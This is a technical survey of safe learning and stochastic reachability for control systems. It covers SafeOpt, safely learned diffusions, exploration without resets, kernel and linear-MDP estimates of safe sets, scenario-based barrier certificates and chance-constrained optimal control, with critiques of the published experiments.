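One test used records of 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, in 126 electrode configurations. The aim was to find configurations that produce strong muscle activity without trying any that produce activity below a threshold. SafeOpt explored much of the reachable set safely, while a standard algorithm with no safety rule soon went below the threshold.

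In SafeOpt, one decision has no effect on the next, so it is not a method for controlling a system over time. Its safety threshold, h, applies to the average result, so a therapy with an average response above h counts as safe even if individual responses fall below h.

### Learning a diffusion from safe runs

In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) apply the loop to a system that moves randomly, and put the bounds on a probability. The system is a controlled diffusion with unknown drift and noise strength. The initial state of every run is drawn from the same distribution p₀. The learner chooses from a family of controls u_θ that may depend on time and the state, each specified by a short list of numbers θ.

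Let s(θ, t) be the probability that the state is in the constraint set A at time t under control θ. The safety level of a run of length T is the lowest value of s(θ, t) from time 0 to T, and it must be at least 1 − ε. Let r(θ, T) be the probability that the run ends in a *reset region*, from which the system can return to a new initial state drawn from p₀. This probability must be at least 1 − ξ.

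Each iteration has five steps:

1. Run the chosen control Q times for a time T, and record the states at a chosen time t ≤ T.
2. Smooth the Q recorded states into a probability density. Integrate it over A to estimate s(θ, t), and over the reset region to estimate r(θ, t).
3. Fit regression models to the results from all iterations. They predict the density, the safety probability ŝ and the reset probability r̂ for controls and times not yet tried, with an uncertainty σ(θ, t) that grows with distance from the data.
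4. Admit a control θ with run length T if ŝ(θ, t′) − β_s σ(θ, t′) ≥ 1 − ε at every time t′ up to T, and r̂(θ, T) − β_r σ(θ, T) ≥ 1 − ξ.
5. Among the admitted controls and times, choose the one with the largest σ(θ, t). Stop when none exceeds a chosen threshold η.

The factors β_s and β_r decide how cautious the method is. After M iterations, the proof uses

β_s = √M × (largest error in step 2) + ‖s‖.

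The last term is the *norm* of the safety function in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a family of functions the regression can represent. The norm is large for functions that are large or vary sharply. If Q is high enough, the first term is at most 1, so β_s = 1 + ‖s‖ is sufficient.

The main theorem has three assumptions. The engineer must know a safe seed and a resettable seed, and the density of the state must vary smoothly with the control, the time and the state. A number ν measures this smoothness, and it must exceed half of n or half of m + 1, whichever is larger, where n is the number of state variables and m the number of control parameters. With enough runs per control, the following then holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

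- Every control that the learner tries meets both thresholds, and so does every control in the final admitted set.
- The search stops after a number of iterations M of order at most η^(−2/(1−α)), for any α above (m + 1)/(m + 1 + 2ν).
- For the admitted controls, the errors in the predicted density, safety and reset probabilities are at most proportional to η.

"Enough runs" means that Q grows roughly as M^((2ν+n)/(2ν−n)). With four state variables, two control parameters and ν = 7, halving η multiplies the bound on the number of iterations by about 5 and the runs needed per iteration by about 21, so the total number of runs rises about 110-fold.

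The theorem does not establish how many of the truly safe controls the final set contains. Bonalli (2025) acknowledged this gap in a talk also called *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* and announced a new result that the set grows towards the true one at a known rate.

### A robot near a patch of turbulence

The experiment simulates a robot that starts near the origin of a plane and has to stay within ±10 in both coordinates. The noise has strength 5 at (5, 5) and fades with distance to about 0.01 at the origin. A control consists of two directions, each held for three time units, after which a fixed controller steers the robot back. The run should end within 2.5 of the origin. Brogat-Motte and colleagues gave the learner one safe control and ran 1,000 iterations at each of four settings, with ε and ξ both equal to 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, or with no thresholds. The 1,000 iterations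 took about 32 minutes on a laptop.

Looser thresholds let the learner cover more of the control space and gain information faster. Strict thresholds slowed exploration near controls whose safety or reset probability was close to the threshold.

Brogat-Motte and colleagues compared the predicted safety probabilities with simulated ones for 1,000 randomly chosen controls. The mean squared error was 0.70 at ε = 0.1, 0.52 at 0.3, 0.37 at 0.5 and 0.0023 without thresholds. The first three figures are poor, since guessing 0.5 for every control would give an error of at most 0.25. They probably reflect controls that the learner never came near, where this kind of regression predicts a value close to zero and so treats the controls as unsafe even when most of them are safe. These errors are on the safe side, and the theorem guarantees accuracy only for admitted controls. For three admitted controls,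 the predicted densities had means and variances similar to those of the true runs.

In the experiment, Brogat-Motte and colleagues set the confidence factors for exploration heuristically and estimated the safety of each candidate from 200 simulated paths, so the experiment does not test the theorem. With the values of n, m and ν used above, the theorem would require about 250,000 runs per control for 1,000 iterations, multiplied by an unspecified constant.

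### Safe controls and safe starting states

S\*(ε) contains starting states, each judged by the best policy available from it, whereas the admitted set of Brogat-Motte and colleagues contains controls, all judged from the same initial distribution. The admitted set therefore gives no information about starting points outside that distribution. It also averages over the starting points it covers, so at ε = 0.1 a control that always fails from a tenth of them and never from the rest is admissible.

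Even if every run starts from the same state, an admissible control does not show that this state belongs to S\*(ε). The safety level applies to each moment separately, like a stagewise constraint, while S\*(ε) requires a joint guarantee. Discrete-time planners can get a joint guarantee by dividing ε among the time steps, but that doesn't work here because there are infinitely many moments.

The two guarantees coincide if leaving A is irreversible, as in a crash, because any run inside A at time T must have stayed there throughout. An engineer could make exits irreversible by counting a run as unsafe from its first exit onwards. The confidence bound on ŝ would still hold if this new safety function had a known norm. The density estimates could not be used unchanged, because stopping runs at the boundary concentrates probability there, which leaves no smooth density to estimate.

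The permitted risk also applies to every run, so violations accumulate during training. If the learner runs 1,000 controls 200 times each at ε = 0.1, as many as 20,000 of the 200,000 runs may be outside A at any given moment. These violations are harmless in a simulator but could destroy many real drones. SafeOpt avoids this problem because its unknown function is fixed, so it makes no unsafe choices if its confidence bounds are correct.

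### Learning without resets

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, keep this stronger guarantee for a system that moves, and do without resets. The system follows

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + w(k),

where f is unknown. The disturbance w is both random and bounded. The safety guarantee relies on the bound and holds for every disturbance within it, while the learning relies on the statistical properties of the noise. There is thus no risk level ε, only a confidence 1 − δ that the learned bounds on f are correct. The target is closer to Bertsekas's R\* than to S\*(ε), and Gaussian noise is excluded unless the engineer truncates it.

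A Gaussian process gives a set of candidate functions that contains the true f with probability at least 1 − δ. A policy is *pessimistically safe* if, for every candidate and every admissible disturbance, it keeps the system within the limits and brings it to a known safe set. This known safe set, the seed, must be robustly invariant, and the controller must be able to steer the system between any two states in it.

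The learner cannot steer precisely with an uncertain model, so it cannot simply travel to the state it knows least about. Instead, it looks for a pessimistically safe policy that would reach a very uncertain state if one of the candidate models were true. Running this policy is safe and informative whether or not the system follows the predicted path. If the system follows it closely, the learner collects data in an uncertain region. If the system strays further than noise and small model errors can explain, the data show that the model was wrong somewhere along the way.

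Prajapat and colleagues call their goal *maximum safe dynamics exploration*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the system never leaves its limits, the search ends after finitely many steps, and the learner can then certify essentially every policy that meets two conditions. The policy must be safe by a margin under the true dynamics, and a continuous path of such policies must link it to one already certified. The certified version may need a few extra steps to reach the right starting point within the safe set. The theorem of Brogat-Motte and colleagues does not guarantee this coverage.

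The margin, or tolerance, cannot be arbitrarily small when there is noise. The search ends when no reachable state has an uncertainty above

e + L_w × (1 + c + c² + … + c^(H−1)) × (e + w_max), with c = L + L_w.

Here e is the smallest uncertainty worth measuring, H is the number of steps in a plan, and w_max bounds the noise. L limits how fast the dynamics vary, and L_w limits how fast the uncertainty varies. For L = 1, L_w = 0.2 and H = 20, this stopping level stays above 37 times the noise bound, however small e is. The worst-case treatment of noise therefore limits what the learner can certify as well as how it behaves.

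Exploring everything is wasteful if the system has only one task. A second algorithm, SageDynX, compares the best reward possible under any candidate model with the reward it can already guarantee, and stops exploring once the two are close. It always keeps a safe route back to the known set but rarely has to take it. In simulations of a drone with six state variables and a racing car with four, its cumulative distance from the path of a controller given the true dynamics was about a tenth that of two alternatives, one that never learned and one that explored before pursuing the task.

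Prajapat and colleagues concede that the worst-case bound on the noise may be too cautious. They suggest replacing it with standard stochastic predictions, which would weaken the guarantee to a probabilistic one.

### Seeds, resets and smoothness bounds

All three methods depend on a seed, and an engineer with an unfamiliar machine may not have one. Brogat-Motte and colleagues say that a single safe control is enough, but that learning cannot begin without it. They add that many systems start in safe conditions. At time zero no control has had any effect, so every control is as safe as the initial distribution, and the learner can begin with very short runs and lengthen them. Prajapat and colleagues have a stronger requirement, an invariant set that works for every candidate model. They suggest constructing one around an equilibrium from a sample of candidates, which requires a fairly good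 model at the outset. The seed also limits the result, because the methods cannot reach safe behaviour that an unsafe region separates from the seed.

Brogat-Motte and colleagues note that operators can usually reset drones and driving robots, at least in training, but can often reset a batch chemical reactor only in its early phases, before irreversible reactions occur. Bonalli conceded in his talk that resetting might be hard, but argued that the assumption is not very strong because the reset can wait for a suitable event rather than happen at a fixed time. Other safe-learning methods assume a recovery controller or an emergency action instead, according to *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), which builds a safe set directly from data.

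The most damaging objection concerns the norm bound, which sets the width of the confidence intervals. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently have no way to derive such a bound from what they know about a machine. They also found that every earlier implementation of a SafeOpt-type algorithm they knew of had replaced the proven interval width with a rule of thumb, usually two standard deviations, which voids the guarantee. The rule of thumb is tempting because the proven intervals can be very wide. At the hundredth trial with δ = 0.01, the SafeOpt paper's formula gives a half-width of more than 480 standard deviations, even if the term for the complexity of the problem is only 1. Newer formulas give intervals only slightly wider than the rule of thumb, but they still need the norm bound. In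 numerical experiments, a norm bound that was too low led to significant safety violations.

Brogat-Motte and colleagues consider knowledge of the norm a reasonable minimum for safe learning. When the norm is unknown, they recommend a deliberately high guess, which slows exploration but keeps it safe. This works only if the guess is high enough, which is hard to confirm from data. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the longer study behind the objection, explains that the available numerical methods yield lower bounds on the norm, not upper ones. Brogat-Motte and colleagues also mention, as future work, starting with a guess and doubling it when necessary, but an unsafe run may be the first sign that the guess was too low.

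Fiedler and colleagues propose basing safety only on a Lipschitz constant and a bound on the measurement noise, both of which an engineer may be able to get from physics or detailed simulations. Their algorithm, LoSBO, stayed safe and performed well in their tests. This approach does not transfer directly to Brogat-Motte and colleagues' problem, because a probability estimated from a limited number of runs has no useful error bound that holds with certainty. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as the norm. It instead estimates the norm from data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. Any such estimate needs a further assumption about the function, since finitely many measurements cannot rule out a narrow dip between them.

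## Estimating the safe set from data, 2019 to 2026

The safe-learning methods of Brogat-Motte, Prajapat and their colleagues certify controls or policies. S\*(ε), as originally defined, is a set of starting states. An engineer can try to estimate this set from recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, the input applied there and the next state. The estimated set needs both a safety level 1 − ε and a confidence 1 − δ.

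### Averaging over similar transitions

The recursion for the safety probability V_k uses the transition probabilities only to compute the average E[V_{k+1}(s′)]. Thorpe and Oishi (2019), in *Model-Free Stochastic Reachability Using Kernel Distribution Embeddings*, replaced this average with a weighted sum over M recorded transitions:

V̂_k(x) = 1_A(x) × Σ w_i(x) × V̂_{k+1}(y_i), summed over i = 1, …, M.

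Here y_i is the next state in record i. The weight w_i(x) is large if that record began at a state and input similar to those at x. A *kernel* measures this similarity. The kernel used here is exp(−distance²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical states and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The weights come from a least-squares regression with a penalty λ to prevent overfitting. For example, if three records have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their next states have safety probabilities 0.98, 0.95 and 0, the estimate at x is 0.775.

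The method needs no model of the dynamics or the noise, and no grid, because it computes values only at the recorded next states and the starting states of interest. Thorpe and Oishi tested it on a double integrator with no control input, whose two coordinates had to stay between −1 and 1 for three steps. With 1,024 simulated transitions, the method estimated the safety probability of 10,201 starting states in 0.43 seconds, compared with 32 seconds for the ordinary recursion. The largest error was 0.074, which is too large for strict safety levels, since guaranteeing a true probability of 0.95 would require an estimate of 1.024.

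Thorpe and Oishi also ran the method on a chain of 10,000 integrators, which took 31 seconds for one starting state. They did not report the run's accuracy, and the published settings give reason to doubt it. In 10,000 dimensions, the noise in one step typically moves the state by about 10. With their kernel width of 0.1, two states that far apart have a similarity of e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero. *SReachTools Kernel Module* (Thorpe, Ortiz and Oishi, 2020) describes a later software version that handled a million-dimensional system made of repeated copies of a planar drone.

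The 2019 guarantee is that the error converges to zero in probability as the number of records grows, provided that λ shrinks slowly enough. It gives no usable error bound for 1,024 records or any other finite number. Thorpe, Ortiz and Oishi (2020), in *State-Based Confidence Bounds for Data-Driven Stochastic Reachability Using Hilbert Space Embeddings*, derived one. With a Gaussian kernel, the error that one step adds at x is, with probability 1 − δ/2, at most

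B(x) = 2 × √( Σ w_i(x)² ) + (3/λ) × √( ln(2/δ) / 2M ).

The first term is smaller where many records lie near x. If the weight is spread evenly over 100 records, this term is 0.2. The second term is 0.14 for 1,024 records, λ = 1 and 99% confidence. Over N steps the bound is N × B(x), so the second term alone contributes 0.43 over three steps. Convergence requires a smaller λ, but at λ = 0.1 the second term rises to 1.4, and a bound above 1 is useless for a probability.

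The bound also assumes that each V_k belongs to the family of functions that the kernel can represent, which the recursion violates. For a Gaussian kernel these functions are continuous, whereas V_k usually jumps at the edge of the constraint set. Thorpe and colleagues use the bound to judge estimates at individual starting states and do not compute a safe set. The set of states with high estimates is neither an inner nor an outer approximation of the true safe set.

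### One-step sets for unknown linear systems

Linear dynamics let an engineer work with very few records. Modares (2022), in *Data-driven Safe Control of Uncertain Linear Systems Under Aleatory Uncertainty*, starts from a given polytope Q and looks for a feedback rule u = Kx that makes Q *λ-contractive in probability*. This means that from every state in Q, the next state lies in λQ, a copy of Q shrunk by a factor λ below 1, with probability at least 1 − ε. Q is then a one-step probabilistic controlled invariant set (PCIS), a set in which trajectories that start there remain with a given probability. Over t steps, the guaranteed probability of staying in Q falls to (1 − ε)ᵗ.

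A linear programme finds K directly from recorded states, inputs and noise values, without first identifying the dynamics. In a simulated system with four state variables and three inputs, five records were enough, whereas identifying the model would have taken seven.

The reported safety of this controller is not credible. With the published feedback rule, the constrained variable follows x₂(k+1) = 0.216 × x₂(k) + w(k). The noise w(k) has variance 0.1, and x₂ must not exceed 0.1. From the starting value of 0.1, about 40% of runs should break the limit on the first step, yet Modares reports no violations in 100 runs. Also, the confidence formula for an estimated noise covariance depends on the largest possible size of the noise, which is infinite for a Gaussian.

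### A lower bound at every stage

To certify a whole set, an engineer needs a lower bound on the safety probability that holds at all its states simultaneously. Kazumune Hashimoto, Yulong Gao and colleagues derive such a bound in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, published in April 2026. They assume that the system is a *linear Markov decision process* (linear MDP), in which the probability of moving from state x under input u into a region R is

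P(R | x, u) = φ₁(x, u) × ν₁(R) + … + φ_d(x, u) × ν_d(R).

The engineer knows the d functions φ, called *features*, but not the measures ν. "Linear" refers to the probabilities, so the motion may be nonlinear. The three-state machine with its gentle and hard inputs is a linear MDP because each combination of state and input has its own feature, equal to 1 for that combination and 0 for all others.

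Under this assumption, the average of any function V over next states equals θ · φ(x, u), where θ is a list of d unknown numbers. The engineer can therefore estimate these d numbers by regression instead of estimating a separate distribution for every state and input.

Let Q be a set of states inside A, and let V_k be the highest probability of staying in Q from step k to step N. The method computes a cautious estimate V̂_k, starting from V̂_N = 1 in Q and 0 elsewhere. For each earlier step k, working backwards, it does the following:

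1. Take a fresh batch of recorded transitions.
2. Label each transition with the value of V̂_{k+1} at its next state.
3. Fit θ̂ by regularised least squares, so that θ̂ · φ(x, u) predicts the labels.
4. Subtract a margin to get ℓ_k(x, u) = θ̂ · φ(x, u) − β × σ_k(x, u). The factor σ_k is small for features that the batch covers well and large for those it covers poorly.
5. In Q, set V̂_k(x) to the highest ℓ_k(x, u) over all inputs, cut off at 0 and 1. Outside Q, set it to 0.

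The factor β is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ_k, ℓ_k(x, u) is at most the true average of V̂_{k+1} for every state and input. This step needs a fresh batch because the labels depend on the later regressions. If all the regressions shared one batch, the label errors would depend on the transitions used in the next regression, and the confidence bound would no longer apply.

If all N of these bounds hold, V̂_k never exceeds V_k. The proof works backwards. The two are equal at step N. Suppose that V̂_{k+1} ≤ V_{k+1} at every state. Then, for every state and input,

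ℓ_k(x, u) ≤ E[ V̂_{k+1}(s′) ] ≤ E[ V_{k+1}(s′) ].

The first inequality is the confidence bound, and the second holds because averaging preserves order. Maximizing both sides over the input gives V̂_k ≤ V_k, so the claim also holds at step k. If the δ_k add up to at most δ, all the bounds hold with probability at least 1 − δ by Boole's inequality. When they do, every state with V̂_0 ≥ 1 − ε has a true probability of at least 1 − ε. With Q = A, these states form an inner approximation of S\*(ε).

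The approximation can require a lot of data. In the three-state machine, the true probability of staying safe for three steps from the centre is 0.9715, so the centre belongs to S\*(0.05) with a margin of 0.0215. Each of the three regressions uses up part of that margin. With the standard formula for β and 99% confidence, certifying the centre takes about nine million transitions, divided equally among the three steps and the four combinations of state and input. An engineer who already knew the best policy could confirm the same fact with about a thousand three-step runs. The method needs more data because its bound covers every state and input, which lets it find the policy as well.

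For a continuous state space, Hashimoto and colleagues evaluate V̂_k on a grid. They lower each ℓ_k by a further d × L × h, where h is the grid's resolution and L bounds how fast the features change with the state. The set of inputs must still be finite.

### Separate data for searching and checking

The guarantee above applies to a set Q chosen before the engineer sees the data. To find a PCIS, Hashimoto and colleagues use Gao and colleagues' iteration with the estimate V̂_0 in place of the true probability.

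If every pass uses the same data, the final set depends on the errors in those data. The search is more likely to keep a state whose safety the data happen to overstate, and rechecking that state on the same data repeats the overstatement. The risk of accepting an unsound set also grows with the number of candidates. If 20 unsound sets each had an independent 5% chance of passing the test, the chance that at least one would pass would be 64%.

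The remedy is to search for a candidate set with one dataset, called "grow", and check it with an independent one, called "certify". The algorithm collects the certify dataset after it has fixed the candidate, then runs the backward recursion on that dataset once, for the candidate only. It accepts the candidate if every state in it has a lower bound of at least 1 − ε. Because the candidate doesn't depend on the certify dataset, the original guarantee applies, and an unsound candidate passes with probability at most δ.

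This limits how often an unsound candidate passes. It doesn't limit the share of accepted sets that are unsound, because if the search produced only unsound candidates, every accepted set would be unsound, however small δ was. Each new candidate needs its own certification data. With δ = 0.01, Boole's inequality gives a probability of at least 80% that no unsound set passes in 20 updates.

The policy that collects the certification data must not depend on the grow data or on the latest safe set, so the engineer has to ensure its safety another way, for example with a controller known to be safe from the start.

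### The learned set as a shield

An accepted set can serve as a safety filter, or *shield*, for a reinforcement learner. For a one-step horizon, the shield permits the inputs with ℓ_0(x, u) ≥ 1 − ε. It replaces any other input with a permitted one, such as the one with the highest reward estimated by the learner. The learner's transitions are added to the grow dataset, which may later yield a larger set. In the published algorithm, a new set replaces the old one only if it passes certification and contains the old one.

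The engineer has to provide the first shield, which requires knowing a set and a choice of inputs that keep the next state in that set with probability at least 1 − ε. If the state leaves the current set, the run ends or the system resets.

When the one-step guarantee is applied repeatedly, the guaranteed probability of staying in the set falls with each step. For the state to stay in the set for 4,000 steps with probability 99%, ε would have to be about 2.5 in a million. If the guarantee instead covers N steps at once, the permitted inputs differ from step to step, and each is safe only if suitable inputs follow. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that a learner cannot combine these inputs freely and keep the N-step guarantee.

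They tested the shield on a version of MountainCar, a standard learning problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. The car's position had to stay between −1.5 and 0.6 and its velocity between −0.07 and 0.07. They trained two algorithms, DQN and SARSA, with 30 random seeds each. A run counted as fully safe if none of its 4,000 training steps was unsafe.

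| Learner | Fully safe runs | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, no shield | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| DQN with shield | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| SARSA, no shield | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| SARSA with shield | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The shield prevented every violation in 30 training runs, but this shows with 99% confidence only that the risk of an unsafe run is below about 14%. SARSA reached the goal less often with the shield, probably because the car has to move fast to climb the hill and the shield restricts its inputs near the limits.

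The experiment does not test the theorem. The car's motion has no randomness, the paper does not report ε, N or the confidence level, and a hand-tuned number replaces the theoretical margin. The linear model cannot be exact either, because finitely many features cannot represent infinitely many distinct next states that each occur with certainty. The theorem's allowance for the grid would also have emptied the set. With the experiment's 200 × 30 grid and 108 features, scaled as the theorem requires, this allowance is above 5, while a probability cannot exceed 1. Hashimoto and colleagues describe the repeated online use of the shield as a practical template, not a certified procedure.

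### Safety for ever with an unknown disturbance distribution

Wu and colleagues assume more about the dynamics and obtain a guarantee without a time limit. The engineer knows the function f in x(k+1) = f(x(k), d(k)), which already includes any controller, and the compact set D of possible disturbances. She doesn't know the probability distribution of the disturbances, but she can draw independent samples from it.

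Their infinite-horizon theorem shows that such a guarantee requires a robust invariant set inside the compact constraint set A, so the procedure has two parts. The engineer first computes such a set, the core S, which the system cannot leave once inside, whatever the disturbance in D. S depends only on f and D, and computing it requires no samples. She then looks for states from which the system will probably reach S without leaving A.

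For the second part, the procedure looks for a function h that is at most 0 outside A and satisfies

h( f(x, d) ) ≥ γ × h(x)

for every state x in A outside S, where γ is greater than 1. Suppose that a run starts at a state where h is at least β > 0. As long as the condition holds, h grows by a factor of at least γ at each step, so the state cannot leave A. But h cannot exceed its maximum H outside the core, so the state must enter S within

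K = ⌊log_γ(H/β)⌋ + 1 steps.

If γ = 1.1 and h starts at a quarter of H, for example, K is 15.

Wu and colleagues require this condition at all states x, but only for M sampled disturbances. Requiring it for every disturbance in D would be a worst-case test. The scenario formula of Campi and colleagues gives a sufficient M based on the number of adjustable quantities, which is one for each coefficient of h plus one for a scaling variable in the optimisation.

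With confidence 1 − δ, a new disturbance satisfies the condition at all states simultaneously with probability at least 1 − ε. A run that starts where h ≥ β therefore reaches S, and stays in A forever, with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴷ. Here ε bounds the risk at each step before the system reaches the core, so the total risk can be larger.

The engineer can fit h and certify it with the same samples because the scenario formula requires more samples for each adjustable coefficient. Some auxiliary polynomials in the optimisation would add many more coefficients, so Wu and colleagues fix them beforehand with a separate dataset of the same size, another use of sample splitting. The guarantee covers all values of β at once, so a single function h gives a family of nested sets, with stronger guarantees for the smaller ones.

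### How large the certified sets are

All the experiments used δ = 0.001. The main ones used ε = 0.03, which required 1,528 samples for a two-dimensional polynomial of degree 4 and 2,394 for one of degree 6. The table gives the certified share of the constraint set in four of the nine test systems, averaged over three sets of random seeds. For the worst-case column, the condition on h had to hold for every disturbance in D.

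| System | Robust core | Worst-case certificate | Sampled, safe for ever with at least 80% | Sampled, safe for ever with at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc example | 10% | 10% | 43% | 74% |
| Predator and prey | 67% | 79% | 89% | 92% |
| Nonlinear oscillator | 30% | 30% | 57% | 64% |
| Six-dimensional ball | 6.5% | 6.5% | 19% | 73% |

In the disc example, a point in the plane must stay within a circle of radius 1. At each step, its distance r from the centre is multiplied by |0.5 + (0.4 + r²) × d|. The disturbance d can lie anywhere between −1 and 1 but has a standard deviation of only about 0.07. The core contains the points with r² ≤ 0.1. It is the largest robust invariant set, so a worst-case method cannot enlarge it. The sampled certificate extends well beyond the core because large disturbances are rare.

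Even so, the certified sets are far smaller than the true ones. From the edge of the disc, it takes a disturbance of about five standard deviations to push the system out on the first step, and two typical steps bring it into the core. The true probability of staying in the disc forever is above 99.999% from every point, so at a required level of 80% the true safe set is the whole disc, but the method certifies only 43% of it. With 1,528 samples, the method has to allow for a 3% risk at every step, although the actual risk is negligible. It also excludes some safe states because it requires one function h to grow by a fixed factor at every step.

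In the disc example, reducing ε from 0.15 to 0.03 raised the number of samples from 306 to 1,528 and the computing time from 21 to 179 seconds. The smaller ε strengthened the guarantee for a given K, but each new sample added a constraint on h, so the largest region the method could certify became smaller.

A small core can still produce a large certified region. In the predator–prey system, a core covering 66% of the constraint set led to a certified region covering 94%, and a core covering only 12% led to one covering 89%. However, a smaller core can take longer to reach, which can weaken the guarantee. Wu and colleagues simulated this system from 100,000 states outside the core. From every state, the condition on h held in more than 99.6% of single steps, compared with the guaranteed 97%. Simulated survival rates over 1,000 steps also exceeded the guaranteed infinite-time levels.

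An earlier method by Wu, Xue and colleagues uses the same kind of samples to certify safety over a finite horizon. It covered almost the whole disc, but guaranteed only a 0.97ᵏ probability of staying safe for k steps, which is below 5% after 100 steps. From a point 0.45 from the centre, the new method guarantees a 94% probability of staying safe for ever, because its bound includes only the two steps needed to reach the core.

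### What the engineer must know in advance

| Method | Known in advance | Horizon | Resulting set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorpe and Oishi | No model, but a suitable kernel and recorded transitions | N steps | An estimate that may include unsafe states |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | Features that describe the transitions exactly, a finite set of inputs and a first safe set | N steps, renewable at a growing risk | An inner approximation with confidence 1 − δ |
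| Wu and colleagues | The dynamics and the range of the disturbance | Infinite | An inner approximation with confidence 1 − δ |

An engineer with no model can use only the kernel method, and its output is best treated as a guide to where to test further. The features in the second method are hard to justify for a physical machine. If they do not describe the transitions exactly, neither the regression bound nor the certification step is valid, and splitting the data does not help because both datasets are analyzed with the same wrong model. The assumptions of the third method are easier to check when the dynamics come from physics. Overstating the disturbance range is safe but shrinks the core, possibly to nothing. Understating it can invalidate the infinite-time guarantee, since a disturbance outside the assumed range could push the system out of the core.

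The methods also differ in whether they optimize the policy. The second method optimizes the input at each step, so with Q = A it approximates S\*(ε). The kernel method can do this in principle, but Thorpe and Oishi tested it only with fixed policies. The third method always evaluates a fixed policy π, so it approximates an infinite-horizon version of S^π(ε).

These papers take the 2008 recursion from different sources. Thorpe and Oishi cite both Abate and colleagues' 2008 *Automatica* paper and Summers and Lygeros's reach-avoid work. They take their recursion from Summers and Lygeros and change only how it computes the average. Hashimoto and colleagues credit the recursion and the definition of a PCIS to Gao and colleagues and do not cite the 2008 paper. Yulong Gao co-wrote both PCIS papers, which use the same iteration. Its first pass computes S\*(ε).

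Wu and colleagues cite neither the 2008 paper nor the work on PCISs. Their proof uses the same backward recursion for the probability of staying in A, but they credit the infinite-horizon result to the 2014 paper by Tkachev and Abate (Abate also co-wrote the original definition). The rest of their procedure comes from barrier certificates and the scenario approach.

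## How optimal controllers use the permitted risk, 2023 to 2026

From a state inside S\*(ε), many policies may be safe enough, and their costs can differ greatly. The recursion of Abate and colleagues finds the safest one, which may cost far more than the requirement justifies. Space missions, for instance, often work to a threshold. Before NASA's rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the Martian atmosphere, ground operators decided whether to correct the course by checking that the probability of a safe landing exceeded 91% and 96% respectively, according to Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*. The control problem is then to

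minimise the expected cost of a run, subject to P( x(k) lies in A for every k = 0, …, N ) ≥ 1 − ε.

If the policy that performs best without a risk limit exceeds the permitted risk, an optimal controller takes exactly the permitted risk, because it could use any remaining risk to improve performance.

### Why ordinary dynamic programming fails

Dynamic programming assumes that the best input depends only on the present state and the time. A joint constraint breaks this assumption when the controller must also minimize cost. Suppose a robot has driven through a forbidden area and out the other side. Its run has already failed, so only the remaining cost matters. A second robot at the same position that has avoided the area can still finish its run safely, so it may need a different input.

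*Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) restores the missing information by adding a whole function to the state, which makes the problem very hard to solve computationally. Ono and colleagues had earlier used an approximation that limits the expected number of steps outside the constraint set to ε. By Boole's inequality, this also limits the probability of any violation to ε. The expected number of violations is an expected sum over time steps, like the objective, so they add a penalty λ for each step outside the set, solve the problem by ordinary dynamic programming, and adjust λ until the expected number of violations is just below ε.

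They tested this on a simulated Mars landing with real terrain data and four million possible positions at each stage. The aim was to minimise the expected distance the rover would drive after landing to visit a set number of scientific targets. With a risk limit of 1%, the expected drive was 637.81 metres. With a limit of 0.1%, the best landing point moved to an area with fewer obstacles, and the expected drive increased to 644.82 metres.

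Boole's inequality overestimated the risk only slightly in their tests. In a path-planning problem with a 10% limit, it bounded the risk at 8.70%, and the simulated failure rate was 8.05%. In the Mars problem with a 0.1% limit, the chosen policy used only 0.016%. Most of the limit went unused there because the risk jumps when the landing point moves, and no value of λ gives a risk in between. Choosing randomly between the two landing plans, with about a 9% chance of the riskier one, would use the whole 0.1% but shorten the expected drive by only about 0.6 metres.

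### A safety record and a price

In 2023 Schmid and colleagues found an exact solution that needs only one extra bit of memory. A binary state b records whether the run has been safe so far:

b(0) = 1_A(x(0)), b(k+1) = b(k) × 1_A(x(k+1)).

It starts at 1 in a permitted state, drops to 0 at the first violation and stays there. The probability of a safe run is the expected value of b(N). With c(x, u) for the cost of a step and c_N(x) for the cost of the final state, the recursion is

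J_N(x, b) = c_N(x) − λ × b

J_k(x, b) = min over inputs u of { c(x, u) + E[ J_{k+1}(x′, b′) ] }.

The controller receives a single reward λ at the end of the run if the whole run was safe. After a violation it can no longer receive λ, so it follows the policy that minimizes cost over the remaining steps.

At λ = 0 the recursion gives the policy with the lowest expected cost. Raising λ never lowers the safety probability or the cost, so *bisection* can find the right value. The algorithm starts with one λ that is too low and one that is high enough, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half of the interval that contains the right value. It then combines the policies for the two endpoints. The combined policy's expected cost exceeds the optimum by at most a quarter of the width of the remaining interval, which halves at every step.

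The combination is a random draw, made once before the run starts. If the cheaper policy is safe with probability V₁ and the safer one with probability V₂, the controller uses the safer one with probability

p = (1 − ε − V₁) / (V₂ − V₁),

and the overall safety probability is then exactly 1 − ε. Two policies are always enough. Each policy corresponds to a point in a plane with cost and safety as its axes, and a random draw can reach any point on the line between two of them.

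*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-step example to show how a reward λ for safety and a random choice between inputs work together. One input has cost 0 and always fails. The other has cost 1 and succeeds half of the time. The required safety probability is 25%. The first input is optimal when λ is below 2 and the second when λ is above 2, so the safety probability is 0 or 50%. At λ = 2 the two inputs are equally good, and choosing each half of the time gives a safety probability of 25% at an average cost of 0.5. Without randomizing, the controller can meet the requirement only by using the second input, at a cost of 1.

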